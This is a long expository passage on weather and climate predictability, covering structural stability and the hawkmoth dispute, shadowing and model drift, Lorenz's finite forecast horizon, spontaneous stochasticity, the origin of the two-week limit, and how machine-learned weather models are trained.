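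The freshman's forecasts fail about as fast as we would expect from ordinary error growth. The average one-week error is 0.0025. If errors double every week, the formula at the start of this section gives an error of 0.1 after five or six weeks, even from a perfect start. The ensemble fails because its spread reflects only the uncertainty in the starting density. If the freshman had added a random error of up to 0.005 to every member each week, as in a stochastic parametrisation, the ensemble would have covered most of the range by week eight. That forecast would be nearly useless, but it would not give false confidence. So the sixth step of the argument seems too pessimistic, at least where forecasters can estimate the size of their model's error by checking short forecasts.

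The freshman's distribution also becomes accurate again later. By weeks 16 and 32, both distributions have moved towards the pond's climatology, which is similar under the two rules. Frigg and colleagues warn that a model and a real system may not have similar climatologies, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-term distribution.

### Structural stability

Two rules f and g are *topologically conjugate* if some continuous and reversible relabelling h of the states turns one into the other:

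h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Two systems f and g are conjugate if you could draw all the trajectories of f on a rubber sheet and turn them into the trajectories of g by stretching the sheet without tearing it. A system is *structurally stable* if every system close enough to it is conjugate to it. Two systems are normally considered close if both the values and the slopes of their rules are nearly the same.

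The mathematicians Andronov and Pontryagin introduced structural stability in 1937 for systems in a plane. In 1962 Peixoto showed that on a wide class of two-dimensional surfaces, every smooth system has a structurally stable system arbitrarily close to it. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in higher dimensions, some systems have no structurally stable system near them.

The frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable, because the slightest friction turns its closed loops into spirals, and no stretching can turn spirals back into closed loops. But if friction reduces the swing by one per cent in an hour, a forecast that ignores it will be wrong about the size of the swing by only one per cent after an hour. We therefore can't infer the size of a forecast error from a lack of structural stability.

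The pond shows the opposite case. Both of its rules stretch the lower half of the range over the whole range and fold the upper half back over it, and the two rules are conjugate. Each true trajectory therefore has a matching model trajectory, but that trajectory starts from a slightly different state, so forecasts made with the two rules from the same state still separate within weeks.

### The hawkmoth dispute

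Erica Thompson, a climate researcher, introduced the term *hawkmoth effect* in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect. It refers to the claim that a model whose equations are nearly correct may still give very inaccurate forecasts.

The main target was climate modelling. Frigg and colleagues criticise UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin 2016) responds on behalf of climate science. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg 2016) treats the hawkmoth case as an argument by analogy and defends several distinctions that might limit its force.

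Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, examine the analogy between structural instability and chaos in detail. In a chaotic system, almost every slightly different starting state leads to a very different future, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly the futures diverge. A system lacks structural stability if even one model in each neighbourhood, however small, has trajectories of a different kind. All the other nearby models might forecast almost perfectly. The definition also doesn't specify how far the exceptional model's forecasts will drift from the truth, or how soon. They point out that astronomers predict the solar system very well although it is not structurally stable.

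They add that the logistic map is a poor illustration of the theorems, because the usual definition of structural stability covers only rules that can be run backwards. The logistic map takes both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84, so nobody can tell from 0.84 which value came before.

They also prove two theorems that show a problem with using the largest one-step error to measure how close two models are. The first theorem shows that adding a small enough amount of any bounded rule to any rule for a single bounded quantity keeps the one-step error as small as desired. Models with nearly every kind of behaviour therefore lie close to every model by this measure. Unsurprisingly, some of them give very different forecasts, but this doesn't show that scientists are likely to make such errors.

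Their second theorem says that infinitely many polynomials have large coefficients but tiny values between 0 and 1. The difference between the two pond rules, 0.08x − 0.40x² + 0.64x³ − 0.32x⁴, is one example. It never exceeds 0.005 within the pond's range, although one coefficient is 0.64. (Their formula for this difference contains a mistake that puts the largest difference at x = 0.5, where the two rules agree exactly, but correcting it doesn't change the point.) They conclude that the freshman made a large error that looks small.

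This objection is only partly convincing, because a more ordinary error has the same effect. If the freshman had the right kind of equation but used 3.98 instead of 4, the largest one-step error would also be 0.005. Starting from 0.3, runs with the two values differ by more than 0.1 after five steps. In a chaotic system, almost any persistent error in the equations, whatever its form, will eventually ruin a detailed forecast. Showing this doesn't require a theorem about structural stability.

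*Structural Chaos* (Mayo-Wilson, 2015) gives a definition closer to the intended analogy. A set of models is structurally chaotic around a given model if, from any one starting state, models in the set that are arbitrarily close to the given model can together reach every region of state space at all sufficiently late times. Mayo-Wilson proves that this holds around any continuous chaotic model if the set contains every model that the available data cannot rule out. But that set includes models that jump at isolated points, which physical laws may never do. He describes the result as a precise version of the old problem of induction, since many different rules fit the same past and imply different futures.

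Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. Their restated claim is that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can provide probabilities for decisions. The 2014 paper made the broader claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model's ability to provide such probabilities.

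Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that both sides accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases. They disagree about how often it is serious and whether structural stability helps to answer that question. Smale's theorem doesn't show how often, because it doesn't give the proportion of models that are stable, and a particular class of climate models might all be stable. Lam still thinks topology can matter, because a model with a different kind of attractor may be useless for some purposes, and this can be recognised without measuring a distance. No one yet knows over what period such differences would affect a climate projection.

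Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Frigg and colleagues want modellers to show that their models are stable, while Nabergall and colleagues want evidence of failure case by case. The second approach is workable for weather forecasts because forecasters can check whether an ensemble is calibrated. A calibrated ensemble's probabilities are reliable enough to act on, whether or not the model is structurally stable. Nobody can run this check on a forecast for 2080, so structural instability is a more serious concern there. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith recommend basing decisions on the best estimate of real-world quantities instead of on what is optimal in an imperfect simulation.

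### Shadowing

Forecast errors alone don't show whether the equations or the starting state is at fault. One way to tell is to check whether any starting state would have given a good forecast. A model trajectory *shadows* the real one while it stays within a chosen distance of it, and the *shadowing time* is the longest that any model trajectory does so. A better starting state will fix the forecast if the starting state was the only problem, so if every starting state near the true one fails, the equations are wrong.

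The table compares the true density in the pond with two of the freshman's forecasts, one from the exact starting density and one from a slightly lower value.

| Week | True density | Forecast from 0.300000 | Forecast from 0.299624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0.2996 |
| 2 | 0.5399 | 0.5376 | 0.5392 |
| 4 | 0.0253 | 0.0225 | 0.0245 |
| 6 | 0.3458 | 0.3208 | 0.3456 |
| 8 | 0.3453 | 0.4476 | 0.3451 |
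| 10 | 0.3473 | 0.0434 | 0.3472 |

The forecast from the wrong starting density, 0.299624, stays within about 0.002 of the true density for all ten weeks, while the forecast from the correct starting density fails. When the equations are imperfect, the starting state that gives the best forecast is generally not the true one. The freshman could find 0.299624 only afterwards, by working backwards from the later densities.

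Because the two pond rules are conjugate, the freshman's model can shadow the true trajectory indefinitely at a distance of a few thousandths, but most models cannot. Frigg and colleagues cite Judd and Smith's result that, under very general conditions, no trajectory of a model stays consistent with the observations forever if the model's dynamics differ from the system's.

Searching for the best trajectory of a weather model takes a lot of computing. Orrell and colleagues found a less demanding test, which they call the *drift*. They restart the model every few hours from the best estimate of the real state, record the error of each short forecast, and add the errors as vectors. Each restart removes the accumulated difference between the forecast and the real state, so the sum mainly reflects errors in the equations.

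The drift also limits how closely the model can shadow the truth. Suppose errors neither grow nor shrink, and the equations push a forecast 90 units off course over some period. If the forecast starts 45 units to one side of the truth, it finishes 45 units away on the other side. No other starting state keeps it closer throughout, so the shadowing distance is at least half the drift. Orrell and colleagues show that the same limit holds approximately for chaotic models, provided that the drift is unrelated to the directions in which errors grow.

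They tested this limit on Lorenz's 1996 system. The model with the constant 9.62 could typically stay within 0.3 of the full system for about 0.34 time units. In one example, the model with the better formula stayed within 0.4 for 2.49 time units. In both cases the drift was less than twice the shadowing distance, consistent with the limit. Across all their experiments with such models, the drift exceeded twice the shadowing distance by at most about five per cent.

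### Model error in weather forecasts

Orrell and colleagues then applied the test to ECMWF's operational model in the winter of 1999–2000, when its grid points were about 60 kilometres apart. They measured errors in wind and temperature at all heights north of 30° north and combined them into one number based on energy. On this scale, ECMWF's ensemble typically altered the starting state by 45 units. The average drift was 138 units in six hours and 315 in a day.

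A model can shadow the analysis to within 45 units only while its drift is no more than 90 units. At a rate of 138 units in six hours, the drift reaches that limit in about four hours. However well ECMWF chose the starting states, no ensemble member that started within 45 units of the analysis would be expected to stay that close for longer than about four hours.

After the first day the drift grew more slowly, because the errors on successive days pointed in almost unrelated directions. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.081. The squares of perpendicular errors add, so the total error grows roughly with the square root of time. Orrell and colleagues also assumed that each new error then grew chaotically, doubling every 2.5 days. Drift and chaotic growth together matched the measured forecast errors closely for about four days. The table shows what their formulas give with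 the measured values.

| Lead time | Drift | Chaotic growth of earlier errors | Drift's share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 315 | 49 | 98% |
| 2 days | 463 | 156 | 90% |
| 3 days | 574 | 321 | 76% |
| 4 days | 667 | 560 | 59% |
| 5 days | 749 | 890 | 41% |

In the third column's calculation, all the growing errors begin as errors in the equations. The forecasts start from ECMWF's analysis and are scored against later analyses, so the initial error is zero by definition. Any error in the analysis either goes unmeasured or counts as drift. The result therefore supports a large role for model error, but it doesn't cleanly separate that error from the effect of inaccurate observations.

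The result also depends on how error is measured. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, square-root growth dominated for only about a day, instead of three. Orrell and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it leaves out most of the state, but a forecaster who cares only about the large-scale pressure pattern could reasonably prefer it. Orrell and colleagues also averaged the forecast error over only five starting dates, all in one winter.

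In a separate experiment, Orrell and colleagues treated a finer version of ECMWF's model as the real atmosphere, so the true state was known. They searched for starting states from which two coarser versions would match the finer one after two days. After fifty rounds of improvement, the best trajectories still missed by 114 and 82 units. In an ensemble made with the coarsest version, none of the 50 runs offset the model error, and the average was about as wrong as the unaltered forecast.

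Several earlier studies, however, had compared different models and found that, under certain conditions, the skill of a forecast depended less on the model than on the starting state. Orrell and colleagues answer that two models can agree because they have similar errors.

Later evidence confirms that model error matters but doesn't give comparable figures for its share of forecast error. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy's landfall in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble correctly predicted that it would hit near New York, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the models, but the two centres also started from different estimates of the state of the atmosphere, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the equations.

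Buizza and Leutbecher's results are more informative, because subtracting the model's average error lengthened their forecast horizons without any change to the starting states. But they don't show how much of today's remaining error comes from the equations. ECMWF's comparison with the ERA5 reanalysis doesn't show this either, because it cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the assimilation system. ECMWF's grid is now much finer than in 1999, and its ensemble includes random variations in the parametrisations, so the four-hour shadowing time may not apply to the current model.

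Over decades, model error becomes important again for a different reason. Averaging surface temperature over ten years removes much of the climate's natural variability but leaves any lasting error in the equations. In forecasts of these ten-year averages, differences between models therefore tend to contribute more uncertainty than natural variability at longer lead times, according to work by Hawkins and Sutton that Lam cites.

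## Is there a horizon that no improvement in measurement can push back?

If a forecaster had exactly the right equations, all the error would come from the starting state. In ordinary chaos, better measurements would then always extend the forecast, because the horizon, T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), grows without limit as the initial error δ shrinks towards zero.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids, possibly including the atmosphere, two slightly different states become as different as two randomly chosen states after a fixed time, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Such a fluid obeys deterministic laws, but an observer who makes any error at all could not tell it from one that behaves randomly.

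Lorenz's three convection equations do not have such a horizon. The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that their forecasts can get as close to the truth as anyone likes if the initial error is small enough. The equations also leave out the interaction between motions of different sizes, on which Lorenz's 1969 argument for a horizon depends.

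### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

Moving air contains eddies of many sizes, from storms thousands of kilometres across to swirls smaller than a millimetre. Suppose forecasters measured the large eddies perfectly but knew nothing about the small ones. Errors in the small eddies would soon cause errors in eddies twice their size, and those would cause errors in eddies twice as large again, until the errors reached the storms. The forecast horizon for the storms is the total time these steps take.

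Valadão and colleagues credit a simple estimate of this total to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. It assumes that an error needs about one turnover time to pass from eddies of one size to the next. In turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones at a steady rate ε per kilogram of air. According to a theory that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941, an eddy of size ℓ then has a typical speed of (εℓ)^(1/3). Dividing the size by the speed gives the turnover time:

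τ = ℓ^(2/3) / ε^(1/3)

Physicists usually describe size by the *wavenumber* k, which is 1/ℓ here, so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

T = T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀

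The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, because the steps at small scales take so little time.

The result depends on the *energy spectrum* E(k), which describes how the air's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. The only combination of k and E(k) with units of time is 1/√(k³E(k)). Kolmogorov's eddies have a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3), which again makes τ proportional to k^(−2/3). If the spectrum is instead proportional to k^(−3), the powers of k cancel, and an error takes the same time to cross every scale. The series becomes T₀ + T₀ + T₀ + …, which grows without limit.

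The table gives the horizon for the largest eddies, in units of T₀, when the error starts in eddies of a given size.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts, relative to the largest | Horizon with a k^(−5/3) spectrum | Horizon with a k^(−3) spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 2.28 | 4 |
| 1/32 | 2.53 | 6 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69 | 11 |
| Vanishingly small | 2.70 | No limit |

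With the k^(−5/3) spectrum, a forecaster who measures everything down to a thousandth of the largest size is within one per cent of the limit. Palmer makes the same point with grid boxes. If a model gives seven days of good forecasts, halving its boxes adds 3.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, then even infinitely small boxes give only 14 days.

Valadão and colleagues also derive a horizon formula for errors larger than the typical speed of the smallest eddies. Let U₀ be the typical speed of the largest eddies. Then, roughly,

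T ≈ T₀ (Δ² − δ²) / U₀²

The formula no longer contains a logarithm, so T does not grow without limit as δ shrinks. If the forecast is useful until its error reaches U₀, an initial error of 0.1 U₀ gives a horizon of 0.99 T₀, and eliminating that error adds only 0.01 T₀. The limit is T₀ here but 2.7 T₀ in the other argument because both arguments give only the order of magnitude.

### Lorenz's estimates

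Lorenz reached his conclusion with a more detailed model. He divided the atmosphere's motions into 21 scales, each half the size of the one before, from 40,000 kilometres down to 38 metres. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give his equation for the growth of error as

d²Z/dt² = CZ

where Z lists the energy of the error at each scale. The numbers in the matrix C describe how strongly an error at one scale feeds errors at another, and they depend on the energy spectrum that the modeller assumes. When the error at some scale became as large as it could get, Lorenz held it at that level and let the others keep growing.

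He noted when the error at each scale reached its maximum. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, the gaps between these times shrank in proportion to k^(−2/3), as in the simple argument. With k^(−7/3) they shrank as k^(−1/3), so their sum was larger, about 4.8 T₀, but still finite. He extrapolated to k^(−3) and concluded that the gaps would then stop shrinking, leaving no limit to how far ahead a forecast could reach.

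Lorenz estimated that atmospheric motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days, and the largest motions for a few weeks.

### Which spectrum does the atmosphere have?

Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, describe measurements from commercial aircraft that show a k^(−5/3) spectrum at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres and a gradual change to k^(−3) at longer ones. Lorenz had assumed k^(−5/3) even for large weather systems, but he used the equations of a two-dimensional fluid, which naturally produces a k^(−3) spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this mismatch the main objection to his model. They rebuilt it with equations that naturally produce k^(−5/3) and still found a finite horizon. They found no finite horizon when they used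 the original equations with a k^(−3) spectrum.

The atmosphere's horizon is finite if the series of crossing times converges at small scales, where the spectrum is k^(−5/3). Suppose an error takes a time τ to cross the 400-kilometre scale. An error that starts in any smaller eddy then gets past that scale within 2.7τ. Reaching 6,400 kilometres takes four more doublings through the k^(−3) range, at τ each, for a total of 6.7τ. The k^(−3) range therefore more than doubles the horizon but does not make it infinite.

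Even a pure k^(−3) spectrum may not allow unlimited forecasts. When Leung and colleagues solved Lorenz's equations for this case, the time for the error at wavenumber k to reach its maximum varied as k^(−0.05). Summing these times over successively smaller scales gives a finite forecast limit of about 29 T₀. In their five pairs of simulations of the full two-dimensional flow, the time varied as k^(−0.24), which gives a limit of about 6.5 T₀. They could not explain why this disagrees with Lorenz's extrapolation, and they leave the question open.

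*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), by contrast, reports that in other simulations of two-dimensional flow, interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable.

### What has been proved

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) called Lorenz's finite horizon "the real butterfly effect", which is also the title of their paper. Lorenz introduced the butterfly in a 1972 talk about his 1969 results, in which he asked how soon uncertainty in the smallest motions would spoil a forecast of a whole weather system. Most people, however, use "butterfly effect" for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

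Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has such a horizon. The basic equations of fluid motion, which include viscosity, are the Navier–Stokes equations. For a two-dimensional fluid, mathematicians have proved the opposite of Lorenz's claim. Leung and colleagues state the result as

error at time T ≤ L(T) × initial error

where L(T) is a finite number. To keep the error at time T below any chosen limit, a forecaster only has to make the initial error small enough, so no horizon is absolute.

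Leung and colleagues reconcile this proof with Lorenz's argument by examining L(T), which grows exponentially with a measure of how sharply the wind changes from place to place. If the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), the smallest eddies contribute most to that measure, so L(T) becomes enormous as a model includes finer detail. It stops growing only when the model includes eddies so small that viscosity smooths them out. According to Leung and colleagues, weather models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to include such eddies.

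Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have an absolute horizon. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, which asks whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

A proof that forecasts could in principle be extended forever would make little difference to forecasters. In the earlier example of a 10-metre-per-second wind, the ordinary horizon formula holds only for errors below about six centimetres per second, and the Lyapunov time is about three thousandths of a second. To gain 100 seconds, the forecaster must reduce the initial error by a factor of e for each of about 32,000 Lyapunov times. Under Valadão and colleagues' formula, the initial error must be roughly 10^(−13,700) metres per second.

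The random motion of molecules limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast. In the smallest eddies, about a fifth of a millimetre across, this motion causes velocity fluctuations of roughly 0.02 millimetres per second. Chaos amplifies these to six centimetres per second in about eight Lyapunov times, so improving the measurements until only thermal noise remained would extend the forecast by about a fortieth of a second.

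Palmer, Döring and Seregin therefore conclude only that atmospheric forecasts behave as if there were an absolute horizon, as long as the errors are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the eddies that viscosity smooths out. They add that this effect is intermittent, and that ensembles can show in advance when it is present.

### Spontaneous stochasticity

Physicists have recently studied what happens in the limit where both the viscosity and the initial error vanish. Two particles drifting in a turbulent wind give the simplest example. Kolmogorov's theory makes the difference in wind between two points proportional to the cube root of the distance r between them. With suitable units, the particles separate according to

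dr/dt = r^(1/3)

Starting from a separation r₀, the solution is

r(t) = (r₀^(2/3) + 2t/3)^(3/2)

The table compares it with ordinary exponential growth, dr/dt = r, after 1.5 units of time.

| Starting separation | Exponential growth | Cube-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 1.015 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000045 | 1.0002 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000000045 | 1.000002 |

With exponential growth, the final separation shrinks with the initial one, but with cube-root growth it approaches 1, so making the initial separation a million times smaller hardly changes the result. If r₀ is exactly zero, the equation has more than one solution, so it does not determine whether the particles stay together forever or separate as (2t/3)^(3/2). When a deterministic equation gives random results even as the noise that triggers them vanishes, the effect is called *spontaneous stochasticity*.

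In a real fluid, viscosity smooths the wind at very small distances, so small differences grow exponentially there. The result therefore depends on whether the noise or the viscosity is taken to zero first. Viscosity still guarantees a single solution if the noise vanishes first, but the solutions remain spread out, however weak the noise becomes, if the viscosity vanishes first.

The same thing may happen to a whole flow, so that identical starting states lead to different weather. Without viscosity, the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations, and mathematicians have proved that these have infinitely many solutions from some rough starting states. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of the subject, identifies this form of spontaneous stochasticity with Lorenz's 1969 effect. It explains that a positive Lyapunov exponent is not enough to produce spontaneous stochasticity, because the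 randomness persists only if the exponent grows to infinity in the limit. *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025) adds that numerical evidence suggests turbulent solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations do not approach any single flow as the Reynolds number increases. The hypothesis is that the probabilities of different flows do approach a limit.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues tested whether molecular motion alone could trigger the effect. Air near the ground has a Reynolds number of about 200 million, while full simulations with thermal noise reach only about 500. They therefore used a *shell model*, which represents all the eddies of one size with a single complex number. They started many runs from exactly the same state but gave each different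 thermal noise.

As the Reynolds number increased, the spread of velocities among the runs settled into a fixed distribution. At the scale examined, this spread was four to five orders of magnitude larger than the direct effect of the noise. Two different kinds of thermal noise gave the same distribution, so the probabilities were predictable even though the individual flow was not.

In these simulations, eddies larger than about ten centimetres became random after 3.4 turnover times. With Bandak and colleagues' values for air near the ground, that is about two seconds for a ten-centimetre eddy and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. Weaker noise does not lengthen these times unless it falls below an extremely low threshold of roughly e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number.

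Valadão and colleagues used a similar shell model to follow a disturbance confined to scales below the smallest eddies. Viscosity shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow exponentially. A disturbance that shrinks to the level of thermal noise cannot be distinguished from that noise. A small enough flap might therefore change the weather in the equations without anyone being able to identify it as the cause.

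A shell model has no geography or real vortices, so these results do not settle how real air behaves. Bandak and colleagues call it an open question whether spontaneous stochasticity occurs in real fluids or in the Navier–Stokes equations. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) uses a model closer to the full equations, a simplified three-dimensional form that keeps only widely spaced wavenumbers.

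### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week limit predates Lorenz's 1969 paper, which meteorologists often credit for it. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit to a 1966 report. The planned Global Atmospheric Research Program needed a great deal of money, and its supporters had hoped to promise two-week forecasts. A committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney examined whether such forecasts were feasible.

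The committee had three global models, in which small errors grew at different rates. The errors did not grow in Cecil Leith's model, doubled every ten days in Joseph Smagorinsky's, and doubled every five days in Yale Mintz's. Mintz's result became the most widely accepted. The committee concluded that the limit of forecasting was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

At that rate, a one-degree error in temperature grows to about seven degrees in two weeks. This is an estimate for ordinary chaos, and it sets no limit on how far better measurements could extend the forecast.

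The two-week figure has survived, although the five-day doubling time behind it turned out to be wrong. By 1970 the accepted doubling time was about three days, and in the early 1980s Lorenz found 2 to 2.5 days in ECMWF's model. At 2.5 days, errors grow sevenfold in one week instead of two. Weather services have since extended useful forecasts beyond a week by starting them from much smaller errors.

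Shen and colleagues argue that Lorenz's 1969 model cannot support the claim that there is a horizon no improvement in measurement can push back. Its equations for error are linear, apart from the rule that stops errors growing once they reach their maximum, so the model is not chaotic. It leaves out friction, radiation, moisture and the contrasts between warm and cold air that feed storms. It also treats the atmosphere as statistically the same everywhere and in every direction. The model's horizon in days depends on the wind speed chosen to set its unit of time.

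The assumed spectrum also matters a great deal. With the original spectrum, motions 625 to 1,250 kilometres across became unpredictable after a day and a half. When Lorenz later repeated the calculation with less energy at some intermediate scales, they remained slightly predictable until day five. Shen and colleagues note that in his later accounts of the two-week limit, Lorenz cited Charney's report instead of his own 1969 paper. They regard the limit as an open question, and cite individual simulations that stayed realistic for up to 30 days.

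These criticisms are convincing against the estimated number of days. They are weaker against a finite horizon, because Rotunno and Snyder found one with different equations. Leung and colleagues' simulations of the full flow, which are nonlinear and include dissipation, also pointed to one.

### How much could better measurements gain?

Meteorologists distinguish between two limits. *Practical predictability* is how far ahead forecasts have skill with current models and measurements. *Intrinsic predictability* is how far ahead they could have skill with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements. Better technology can extend practical predictability but not intrinsic predictability.

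Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated both in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, using ECMWF's nine-kilometre model. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the differences between the members' starting states matched the typical uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large. All the members used identical equations, so the experiment measured only the effect of the starting state.

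| | Realistic initial errors | Errors a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Spread stops growing | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 | About 10 days | 13–15 days |

Cutting the initial errors tenfold extended the forecast by three to five days. If errors double every 2.5 days, the ordinary horizon formula predicts a gain of more than eight days. The gain was smaller because small errors grow faster than large ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the errors by 20 per cent would gain one day, and cutting them by 50 per cent would gain two days.

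A forecast for early January 2016 illustrates the limit. Much of northern Europe was more than five degrees colder than normal, and ECMWF's unaltered forecast from 15 days earlier missed it. A second run, with its starting state changed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. By day 15 the two runs differed from each other about as much as the unaltered forecast differed from the real weather.

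The differences first appeared where it was raining, and after a day they were concentrated there. They then grew and travelled with the storms, and after three days they had spread throughout the middle latitudes. Features smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable in less than three days, those smaller than 400 kilometres in less than five, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres in less than ten.

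To estimate the effect of still better measurements, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula based on one that Lorenz proposed in 1982. Let V be the squared error as a fraction of its maximum. Then

dV/dt = (aV + b)(1 − V)

The term aV describes the exponential growth of errors in weather systems, and b is the error that keeps arriving from smaller scales. While V is small, the solution is approximately

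V(t) = (V(0) + b/a) e^(at) − b/a

The forecast behaves as if its initial squared error, V(0), were larger by b/a, so once V(0) is well below b/a, reducing it further has little effect. According to the fitted formula, any improvement beyond the tenfold cut would extend the forecast by perhaps only hours or minutes.

This last conclusion is less certain than the gain of three to five days, which the runs showed directly. The formula must fail at some small size of error, because at zero error it implies that two identical runs would separate, which never happens in a deterministic model. The experiment did not test where it fails.

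A nine-kilometre grid also does not represent individual thunderstorms, in which errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with an American model on a three-kilometre grid, and errors grew at a similar rate. They warn that errors may grow faster in models with still finer detail, which would make their estimate of the limit too optimistic.

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected that the study had not properly accounted for the effect of model error on the growth of uncertainty, and suggested that a simple formula with a few fitted parameters could give the limit. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) answers that model error is irrelevant to intrinsic predictability, which assumes a nearly perfect model, and that the formula does not serve the study's purpose.

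The reply is right about the definition, but comparing a model with itself measures how predictable the model is. The atmosphere is equally predictable only if errors grow at the same rate in both. Agreement between two models does not show that the rates match, for the reason Orrell and colleagues gave.

Buizza and Leutbecher's horizon of 16 to 23 days is longer than the figure of 14 to 15 days because they counted any detectable skill. Errors approach their maximum so gradually that a little skill can remain after the spread seems to have stopped growing. A detailed forecast of weather systems loses its practical value after roughly two weeks.

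In 2019, useful forecasts reached about ten days at best. ECMWF's current figures are no higher, so most of the possible gain is still to come.

### Errors in large weather systems

Durran and Gingrich argue that errors in large weather systems usually matter more than errors in the smallest eddies, although the convergent series suggests that forecasters should worry most about the eddies. They used Rotunno and Snyder's version of Lorenz's model, changed so that error growth slows smoothly as errors approach their maximum.

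One experiment started with an error only in the smallest eddies, and another with an error of the same energy density only in the largest. The forecast deteriorated almost equally fast in both. An error in the large eddies spreads very quickly to the small ones, saturates them, and then spreads back to larger scales as if it had started in the small ones. Lorenz had reported the same result in 1969, but most later researchers overlooked it.

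Large eddies contain far more energy than small ones, so an error big enough to obscure a small eddy is slight relative to a large one. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, the energy density at 400 kilometres is 40^(5/3), or about 470, times that at 10 kilometres. Complete ignorance of the motions at 10 kilometres degrades a forecast about as much as an error with 0.2 per cent of the energy at 400 kilometres. Because energy is proportional to the square of speed, this is an error of about 5 per cent in the wind. Durran and Gingrich treat it as 0.2 per cent in the wind as well, but even the larger error is small.

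In a half-serious extension of this comparison, butterflies all over the world flap together and completely change the air's motions at a scale of ten centimetres. The effect would match that of an error equal to a hundred-billionth of the energy in motions at a scale of 400 kilometres. Forecasters' errors in large weather systems are far bigger.

Durran and Gingrich compared their simple model with 100-member ensembles of two snowstorms on the American east coast. The ensembles' initial errors had the most energy at the largest scales, and the model reproduced their growth surprisingly well. Removing the model's initial errors at wavelengths below 400 kilometres made virtually no difference after six hours. When they instead removed the errors above 400 kilometres, the error at 100 kilometres took about three times as long to reach the same size.

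The model leaves out thunderstorms and the main process by which large storms grow, so these figures apply best to motions between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres. Within that range, they suggest that forecasters would gain more from measuring large weather systems a little better than from trying to observe every gust.

Lorenz argued that the forecast horizon is finite because, even if forecasters removed every error in the large eddies, the unknown small ones would still limit the forecast. Today's forecasts fail before they reach that limit, mostly because of larger errors that better observations and data assimilation can still reduce.

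## Have machine-learned weather models broken the two-week limit?

Machine-learned weather models have not broken the two-week limit in real forecasts. They beat physics-based models on most scores, but their detailed forecasts also lose their value within about two weeks. The evidence for a longer limit comes from experiments on past weather, in which researchers used records of what happened next to choose each starting state.

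### How a learned model makes a forecast

A learned model replaces the equations of physics with a neural network, a formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its rule as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where N is the network and the step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network learns this step from about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5. With one state every six hours, that is about 58,000 examples. During training, a computer gives the network the state at noon on some past day and compares the output with the reanalysis for six that evening. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to another example.

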